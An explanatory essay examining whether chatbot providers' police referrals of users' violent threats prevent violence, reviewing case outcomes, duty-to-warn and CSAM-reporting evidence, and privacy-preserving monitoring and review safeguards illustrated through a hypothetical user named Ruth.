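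Suppose that 70% of referrals about real attackers arrive in time, that the police can identify 80% of those users, and that they stop 35% of the people they identify. Referrals would prevent about one in five of the attacks (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.35). Identifying everyone would raise that to about one in four, while doubling the share of identified people the police stop would raise it to about two in five. If 7% of 200 referrals concerned real attackers, the referrals would prevent about three attacks. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for chatbots.

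### What happened after known referrals

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, it supported this claim with links to two news stories. It did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how many concerned a threat to a particular person.

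One report is about the Brazilian farmer whose messages OpenAI gave to the FBI. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that Brazil's justice ministry sent the case to the state police in Espírito Santo three days before they arrested him on June 19. The police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son before June 20. If they were right, a delay of a few days at any stage could have led to the boy's death.

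Brenno Andrade, who runs the state's cybercrime police station, comes closest to saying that a chatbot report stopped a killing. He said the officers' findings at the farm corroborated everything the platform had sent. But they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to suicide. Neither the bottles nor the rope establishes that the farmer planned to kill the child, though a test showing poison in the bottles would be further evidence of such a plan. The farmer had also told ChatGPT that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill both him and his son. In September, investigators were still searching his phone for evidence that he had contacted a hitman.

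He denies that he meant to harm the boy. He spent 54 days in custody without being charged and was released because the investigation was running late. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. He now wears an electronic monitor and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. Those restrictions may be protecting the child, but the father would face the same ones if he had never intended to act. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) questioned how much chat logs can prove and said that whole conversations need to be examined.

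The second link leads to a television report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, probably that of the man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. He described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) says the FBI gave the chats to the sheriff's office about six days before the arrest, and that detectives compared them with texts he had sent her. He told ChatGPT in some of the chats that she did not know about the threats, so she could not have reported them herself.

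He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. The judge barred him from contacting the woman or having guns. He had claimed to own a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). This is the best-supported published case, because the texts and the woman's account of his behavior support what he wrote. It is good evidence that a referral interrupted stalking, but it doesn't establish that he would have killed her.

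OpenAI chose both cases from more than 200, and presumably did not choose the weakest. A referral can also end like the South Korean one, in which police found no explosives and the man said he had been joking.

### When the police already had a warning

Attackers have often killed people after someone warned the authorities about them. People had warned the FBI about the gunman who killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. In September 2017 a YouTube user told the FBI about a comment in which he said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". He had posted it under his own name, but the FBI did not identify him. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line about his guns and his desire to kill. The FBI admitted after the attack that it had never passed the call to its Miami office.

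In May 2023, anonymous tips about threats on Discord, a chat service, led sheriff's deputies in Georgia to a 13-year-old boy. He denied writing the threats, and his father said the boy could not use the family's hunting guns unsupervised. The deputies found no grounds for an arrest. Sixteen months later, prosecutors charged the boy with murdering two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School.

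A state commission in Maine found that deputies had grounds to take an Army reservist into protective custody and begin the process of removing his guns weeks before he killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023, but they didn't use that power. In the Tarasoff case too, the clinicians had notified the police before the killing, as *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out.

A chatbot company could help with the first Parkland failure, because it usually has a user's email address, payment details and network address. Once officers have found the right person, the company has little influence over what they do.

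These attacks are a biased sample, since a tip that prevents an attack rarely makes national news. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a US Secret Service study, analyzed 67 disrupted plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Plotters commonly told other people what they intended, and classmates often reported them. This supports the idea that attackers reveal their plans and that a report can lead to them in time. But some of the plots might have come to nothing anyway, and the sample leaves out cases where reporting failed to prevent an attack.

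Whether reporting prevents violence may depend partly on who responds. A threat-assessment team typically includes people such as a psychologist, an administrator and a police officer. They interview the person who made the threat, find out whether that person has the means to carry it out, and arrange help or protection. Such a team could ask Ruth about her hours and her letter, and whether she has a gun.

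*A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (Cornell, Allen and Fan, 2012) randomly assigned 40 schools either to use a threat-assessment procedure or to carry on as before, and compared what happened to 201 students who made threats. Students in the schools with the procedure were more likely to get counseling and a meeting with their parents, and much less likely to get a long suspension or a transfer to another school. This is good evidence that trained teams treat people who make threats less harshly. Serious attacks are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the teams also prevent more of them.

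### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

A reporting rule can also change what people reveal. For example, someone with violent thoughts might avoid a therapist who may have to warn the police. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) tested whether the laws that followed the Tarasoff ruling affected homicide in this way.

States adopted different rules in different years, and some required warnings while others only permitted them. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself before and after a law while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. In simplified form:

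log(homicide rate) = state effect + year effect + *β* × (1 if the state requires warnings, otherwise 0) + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls. *β* is the remaining change associated with the law. *Doing Their Duty* estimates that mandatory laws increased homicide by about 5%. Edwards suggests this may be because patients forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. Therapists may also turn away the patients most likely to create a legal duty.

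The design is much better than comparing states with a law to states without one, but it can't rule out the effects of other local changes at the same time. Many states passed their laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was raising homicide in some states much more than in others. Since 2014, econometricians have also shown that this kind of model can give misleading estimates when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades, because early adopters are then a faulty comparison for later ones.

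The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Americans committed more than 20,000 homicides a year around 1990, so a 5% increase nationwide would mean over 1,000 additional deaths a year. That is a lot to attribute to people deterred from seeing a therapist by a warning law. Edwards's thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also examined killings by people who were not strangers to the victim. That is a sensible check, since therapy patients are more likely to threaten people they know, but a great many of those killings have nothing to do with therapy.

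Behar (2010) concluded in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, a blog post about an early draft of the study, that warnings are malpractice. The study can't support that conclusion because it measures the effect of laws, not of individual warnings. A warning could save the person it reaches even if the law requiring it keeps other patients away from treatment.

The result applies only partly to chatbots, because therapy is a treatment and nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT makes violent people less dangerous. Some threat-assessment professionals fear it makes them more dangerous. If potential attackers stopped confiding in chatbots, they might be no more likely to attack, but the company would no longer have the chance to notice them. The study is still a reason to be careful about a *mandatory* duty to report. OpenAI's current practice is closer to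 the state laws that let therapists decide whether to report.

### Would a duty to report threats overload the police?

The best-studied reporting duty for American technology companies is the duty to report child sexual abuse material. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at platforms, police agencies, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and elsewhere about the CyberTipline, NCMEC's channel for these reports. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. NCMEC considered only 49% of the 2022 reports actionable, because the others lacked information or concerned an image that many people had already reported. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from 5% to 7.6%.

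Grossman and colleagues found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports but had more difficulty deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one image, with nothing to distinguish the one that would lead nowhere from the one that would lead to a child the uploader was abusing. Many companies left important fields blank or failed to mark images that people were sharing as memes. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the research, attributes some of these omissions to staff turnover and to executives who would not spend engineers' time on the forms.

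Interviewees did not want to abolish the system. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to rescuing a child or helping one who faced sexual extortion. A federal employee compared the tipline to 911, where nobody expects every call to end in a prosecution.

A duty to report threats could easily produce the same flood of reports. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the pace of its police referrals. The two kinds of report concern different things, so a new law would not necessarily increase referrals that much. But a law that punished companies only for failing to report would increase them. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, a therapist can always satisfy the duty by giving a warning, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company would want to be able to satisfy its duty the same way, by filing a report.

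Delay would do more damage with threat reports than with CSAM reports, because a report about an attack planned for Friday can't help prevent it if no one opens the report until the following Monday. If 10,000 threat reports a year each took an officer ten hours, they would occupy more than 50 officers full time.

Supporters of a duty can reply that most of these problems have remedies. The Stanford researchers recommended better staffing, forms that fill in the important fields automatically, and a published list of what investigators need, such as location, time and the relevant file or chat. They also wanted companies to keep reported material for at least 180 days and preferably a year, and Congress has since required a year. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several key improvements within months of the study's publication. OpenAI's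 few referrals are also a more manageable starting point than 36 million.

Some of the remedies raise constitutional problems. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent, so NCMEC hesitates to tell companies what to look for because their searches might then count as government searches. A national office for chatbot threats would probably face the same problem. Another appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the company has already viewed it. If courts treat conversations the same way, having a person at the company read each one before referral would save the police time as well as protect the user.

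People with experience inside technology companies disagree about who should judge which threats to take seriously. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, said in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that the police should decide which threats are credible. Sean Zadig, a chief information security officer, said that deciding whether a threat is urgent enough to report takes research into the user. The police have records that a company lacks, including earlier calls to the same address. But with the CyberTipline, companies leave the sorting to officers who can't tell which reports are urgent. A company should at least research the user before reporting a threat, and include what it learned in the report.

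### The missing outcome data

To find out whether referrals prevent violence, a researcher would need the dates of each conversation, report and police response. They would also need to know whether officers found the right person, whether that person had a weapon or had made preparations, what the officers did, and whether any violence followed over the next year or two. OpenAI could publish some of this in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027, but much of it is in police files, and the police would have to share it with the company.

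The outcomes of referrals alone would not show whether reporting prevents violence. If none of 200 reported users attacked anyone, the referrals might have prevented attacks, or none of the users might have been dangerous. A researcher would also need to follow users whom a company flagged and reviewed but did not report. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is the only widely known example of such a user. The most useful comparison is between users who just met the company's criteria for reporting and users who just missed them. If chance decides which reviewer gets a case, a researcher could also compare users assigned to strict reviewers with users assigned to lenient ones, as the Pennsylvania study of forced hospitalization did with patients and doctors.

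Even then the answer could take years. Suppose 5% of borderline users would commit serious violence within a year, and a referral cut that to 2.5%. A study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and OpenAI makes that many referrals in a little over a year. If the rates were 0.5% and 0.25%, the study would need about 9,400 people in each group, and OpenAI would take nearly 12 years to make that many referrals at its current pace. Researchers could get earlier, weaker evidence from more common outcomes, such as whether police found a gun or a court issued a protective order.

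The comparison group also raises a privacy problem, because its members are people the company decided not to report. An independent body could match their names with police records and give the company only totals, but it would still be checking the records of people like Ruth a year after a reviewer had judged them harmless.

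## Ways to monitor abuse with less harm to users

Keeping fewer records makes such a study harder but exposes less of what people like Ruth have written. Most of the techniques for doing this already exist, though providers have seldom applied them to flagged chats. They cost money, take time, or cause the provider to miss some abuse.

### Finding patterns without reading chats

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. It works in five steps, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*:

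1. A model reads each conversation and summarizes it, for instance by naming the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
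5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

An analyst using Clio could learn that many people want help complaining about a manager, but would not see Ruth's name or words. In a test on 19,476 invented transcripts, Clio sorted 94% into the right categories. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can also reduce false flags. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then looked for groups that Anthropic's classifiers flagged often but the model rated as harmless. The classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with résumés, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their characters' weapons. Fixing such an error helps everyone in the group. But this method treats the model's rating as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes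 that the model and the classifiers share.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it weakens the privacy protections by dropping the minimum group size and the final privacy check. It can also trace results to accounts, though only a few authorized employees may see those results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

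Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups study its results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and could not. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found that a local copy of Clio could still leak personal details, and they doubt that the audit is conclusive.

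The descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst", according to the appendix. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. A safety team relying on the descriptions could therefore overestimate how many users are dangerous. The appendix recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, which would be just as useful on a human reviewer's form.

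### Formal privacy guarantees

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one record. For any possible result, it requires

probability with Ruth's conversation ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. A program usually meets the requirement by adding random noise to its counts.

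*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first tool of this kind for summarizing chatbot conversations. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts keywords from a fixed list. A model then describes each group using only the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

This protection removes a lot of detail. At its loosest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found, but at its strictest it covered only 8%. The loosest setting guarantees little privacy, because its values of ε add up to at least 16, which allows a result to be millions of times more likely when a conversation is included than when it is left out. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, not to each user, so someone who has written 50 conversations gets much less protection than someone who has written one.

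Google uses a stronger version in Recorder, its speech transcription app for Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the phone encrypts transcripts from users who have agreed to share data. Google's servers can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that Google can't inspect. A model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The guarantee covers everything a user contributes, and outsiders can check the published code, but current sealed hardware has known weaknesses.

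Google's example uses an ε of 1. Ignoring any allowance for failure, a result can be at most *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely with a user's transcripts as without them. Replacing a dangerous user's transcripts with harmless ones takes one removal and one addition, so the limit becomes *e*², or about 7.4. The hypothetical detector discussed earlier multiplied the odds that a user was planning violence by 950, and most of its flags were still wrong. A tool limited to a factor of 7.4 therefore can't pick out one dangerous person in a million. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that this is true even if a developer writes a question aimed at that person.

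Clio has the same limitation because its ordinary version discards small groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. These tools can help a provider improve its classifiers or discover a spam network, but finding someone who plans to kill a supervisor requires software that examines individual conversations and can identify the account.

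In Europe, even that first scan raises a legal problem. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), an early proposal for this kind of monitoring, notes that the GDPR tightly restricts processing sensitive data, such as health information, and that a provider would probably need explicit consent. But the provider may not know whose data a message contains until it has processed the message. Ruth could consent for herself when she signs up, but not for a coworker whose illness she mentions.

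### Protecting users during review

A provider could store account details separately from flagged text, and use software to replace names and email addresses before a reviewer sees the conversation. The reviewer would decide whether the threat looked serious before learning who wrote it. This would protect Ruth from a reviewer who knows her, and may reduce bias based on her name. Microsoft already hides usernames by default in its workplace monitoring product. Someone must still be able to reveal the identity quickly in an emergency, and the details of a story can identify its author even when names are removed.

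Cryptography can enforce a threshold for access that employees can't override. In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known CSAM in photos uploaded to its cloud. Each match would have given Apple one share of a decryption key, and Apple would have needed about 30 shares to decrypt any of the matched photos. With a threshold of 30, the method hides the key in a polynomial of degree 29, which can be reconstructed from any 30 points, but fewer points give no information about the key. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by Abelson and others that scanning for CSAM on people's own devices creates serious security and privacy risks.

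A threshold like this works for repeated abuse, such as spam or hundreds of attempts to get around a safeguard, but not for threats, because one message may be the only warning. For threats, the provider could require two reviewers to agree before it reveals the account or calls the police.

The table shows what a second reviewer might add to the earlier example of a provider with 1,000 users planning violence.

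| Second review | Planners left | Harmless people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's | 608 | 100 | 86% |
| Second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes | 684 | 5,000 | 12% |

The middle row assumes that the second reviewer also keeps 80% of real cases and 1% of false ones. The last row assumes that, of the cases the first reviewer kept, the second keeps 90% of the real ones and half of the false ones. This is probably closer to what would happen if two people with the same training read the same excerpt. A provider would get more from a second reviewer who had clinical or threat-assessment training and did not know the first reviewer's decision. Requiring agreement loses some real cases, so a specialist should look at disagreements instead of dismissing them automatically.

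Access logs deter employees from snooping, such as by looking up an ex-partner's chats, but only if someone outside the review team reads the logs. Anthropic keeps a log that reviewers can't alter for its most capable models for businesses, which is a good starting point. Hospitals check their logs for staff who open the files of celebrities or neighbors, and an AI provider could do the same for flagged accounts.

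Providers could also keep safety records in a separate database that product, sales and personnel staff can't open. The system would give each record a deletion date when it created the record, and a reviewer who dismissed a flag would move that date earlier. Providers should delete a conversation and its score on the same date. Anthropic can keep a score after deleting the conversation that explains it. The drawback of deletion dates is that reviewers lose history that might reveal a slow escalation. If a reviewer recorded a reason, a provider could extend the date for a specific user without keeping everyone else's conversations longer.

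### Warnings and pauses before bans

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced graduated responses to people who try to use ChatGPT to find CSAM. A warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and directs the user to help. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities.

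The new steps are milder than the policy in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), under which the company reported all uploads of and requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to NCMEC and immediately banned the accounts. It isn't clear how much of that policy the new steps replace. They can't remove the legal duty to report apparent CSAM, so a user who uploads an abusive image should not expect only a warning.

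The case for warnings is that a person searching for the first time may stop and seek help, while a banned user can try another service. OpenAI designed the warnings with groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works with people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behavior. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who helped develop the warnings, independently evaluated a trial of them, but the article gives no results.

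Some evidence comes from a trial on Pornhub's British site, which Scanlan and others evaluated. People who searched for abuse material saw a warning and a link to the charity's helpline. Such searches fell during the trial, and most people who saw a warning didn't search again in the same session. Some may have gone to another site, which the trial could not detect. A chatbot trial would have the same weakness, so OpenAI would need to show more than a drop in repeat attempts on ChatGPT.

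Graduated steps also make false positives less harmful. A social worker who asks how offenders describe such images might lose access for a day instead of losing the account. But removing the conversation also removes the evidence that the flag was wrong. OpenAI could hide the conversation and keep a copy for an appeal, unless it contains material that is illegal to keep.

The evidence on CSAM searches may not apply to violent threats, because someone angry at a supervisor has different motives from someone looking for images. A warning would still be better for Ruth than a ban, as long as it left the rest of the chat open.

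### Making referrals easier to correct

Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the police only relevant excerpts. To avoid misleading the police, an excerpt should include the messages around the threat, the model's replies, and anything the reviewer found that made the threat less credible, such as Ruth's request for help with a complaint.

The provider should also record why it made the referral. A useful record would list the facts the reviewers relied on, the facts that weighed against a referral, the milder responses they considered, and the time of each decision. This might take ten minutes per case, which is little for a company that makes two or three referrals a day. The main drawback is legal. Someone suing the provider could demand the record, so the provider's lawyers may prefer that reviewers write less.

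The provider could tell the user about the report after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the police gave a reason for more secrecy. The notice should name the agency and include the excerpt. Learning of the report might provoke Ruth if she were still dangerous after 30 days, so a reviewer would have to check for new signs of danger before sending the notice.

No AI company has described a procedure for withdrawing a mistaken referral, but existing laws on correcting personal data could serve as models. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organization that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell everyone it disclosed the data to. In the United States, a credit bureau that deletes an error from a consumer's report must notify certain recent recipients of the report if the consumer asks.

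A correction to the police could work the same way. Each referral would have a number and a list of recipients. If the provider learned that someone had hacked the account, or that the "plan" was a chapter of a novel, it would send each recipient a correction explaining what was wrong and asking them to amend or delete their copy. An agency that had forwarded the report would need to forward the correction too. In the South Korean case, both the FBI and the local police would have to receive it.

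OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program through which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, according to Newsroom America. A mistaken signal could affect a user's accounts at other companies, so a correction should reach every company that received the signal.

The provider won't discover most mistakes unless officers tell it what they found. Officers could use a one-page form to report whether they identified the user, found a weapon or closed the case. These reports would also supply some of the missing data on whether referrals prevent violence.

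### Safeguards if monitoring becomes mandatory

All of these measures could be voluntary. A legislature might instead require providers to monitor for the worst kinds of misuse, an idea that de Mello Barreto (2025) examines in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. It concentrates on biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and suggests several limits:

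- Software would scan only for indicators of catastrophic risk that the rules had defined in advance.
- Providers could not send the government conversations in bulk if nothing had flagged them.
- Providers would have to delete the collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it revealed other crimes.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not expand.
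- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

De Mello Barreto draws on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required American banks to keep certain records and report some transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. But chats reveal far more than bank records, and the Court has since given some digital data stronger protection. De Mello Barreto therefore thinks blanket monitoring could be unconstitutional, but acknowledges that safeguards this extensive may be unnecessary.

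These limits would keep Ruth's threat out of the mandatory system, because killing one person isn't a catastrophe in this sense. The restriction on police use is the hardest to defend. Suppose a scan for biological weapons found a credible plan to poison a spouse. A strict rule would stop the police from acting on it, and few legislatures would accept that. Legislatures could allow an exception for an imminent threat to life while still barring the police from using the data for drug offenses or tax fraud.

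Requiring scans also creates the constitutional risk that Congress avoided in the CSAM law by requiring only reports. But de Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report only what a company happens to find may lead some companies to stop looking. They might even move to systems they can't monitor.

### AI that the provider cannot read

A provider can make a conversation unreadable to itself in several ways. The simplest is to run the model on the user's phone or computer, so nothing reaches the company. This works best for small models, since the largest ones need more memory and computing power than a phone has. Another way is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without decrypting either. It is still much too slow for a large chatbot.

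Sealed hardware is more practical today. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a cloud service that keeps a user's data isolated while a Gemini model processes it. Before sending any data, the phone uses remote attestation to check that it is talking to the approved system. An outside auditor validated the initial design, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*. The service's first uses include suggestions and summaries on Pixel phones. Meta makes a similar promise for chatbot conversations in its unreadable WhatsApp mode.

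If the provider can't read a conversation, no reviewer can misjudge it, no contractor can recognize the user, and the provider has no text to give the police. The police would have to get the conversation from the user's device.

The provider would also miss users who describe a gun and a target, attackers who try hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, and banned users who return with new accounts. De Mello Barreto writes that Meta likewise can't detect CSAM in encrypted WhatsApp messages or help police investigate it afterward. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may also be able to remove its safeguards.

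Even so, an unreadable system can have some safeguards. The model can refuse to help, and software inside the sealed environment can show a crisis line or end the chat without telling anyone. The software could also signal the provider when it detected an extreme threat, but users would then have to trust whoever decided what counted as extreme. Nobody could check whether a signal was mistaken unless the user agreed to share the text. A company could reasonably offer an unreadable mode for ordinary conversations and limit it to models that can't give much help with weapons, but it would still miss threats like Ruth's.

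### Ruth's message in a redesigned system

Suppose Ruth sends her threat to a provider that has adopted these safeguards. The time limits here are illustrative.

The classifier flags the message, and a notice appears in the chat saying that the message looks like a threat and that a person may review it. The notice includes an invitation to explain. She writes that she is furious about her hours and isn't going to hurt anyone. The model offers a crisis line number and keeps helping with her letter of complaint.

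Within an hour, a trained reviewer opens an excerpt with the ten messages before and after the threat. Software has replaced all the names, and the reviewer can't open Ruth's other chats. The reviewer sees a target and an opportunity, but no weapon, date or preparation. A dangerous person could write the same explanation, but the letter supports Ruth's. The reviewer records these reasons and dismisses the flag, and the provider tells Ruth.

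| Who | What they see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her chat, the notice and the decision | Until she deletes the chat |
| Classifier | The full conversation | Its score lasts 30 days after the dismissal |
| First reviewer | The excerpt and Ruth's explanation, without names | 30 days after the dismissal |
| Outside examiner | The same record, if it falls in a random sample of dismissed flags | 30 days after the dismissal |
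| Engineers | A description of a large group of similar false flags | No limit, because it contains no individual record |
| Second reviewer, police and the furniture store | Nothing | Nothing to delete |

If Ruth deletes the chat the next morning, the provider erases its ordinary copy on the usual schedule, and the safety copy still expires 30 days after the dismissal.

Suppose she had also written that she had bought a gun and would be waiting for him on Friday. The first reviewer would send the case to a threat specialist, who would read it without knowing the first reviewer's opinion. If both found the threat credible, they could reveal her account and send the police the excerpt, her explanation and their reasons. If she had written that she was already in the parking lot, the first reviewer would call the police immediately and the specialist would check the decision afterward.

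Say the police visit Ruth and find no gun. They tell the provider, which sends a correction to every agency that received the report. Thirty days after the referral, Ruth receives a notice with the excerpt and the name of the police department. The provider keeps the file for a year so that she can challenge it, then deletes it. The police keep their copy for as long as their rules allow.

In the version where the reviewer dismissed the flag, the early deletion means that if Ruth threatened her supervisor again two months later, the next reviewer would not know she had done it before.
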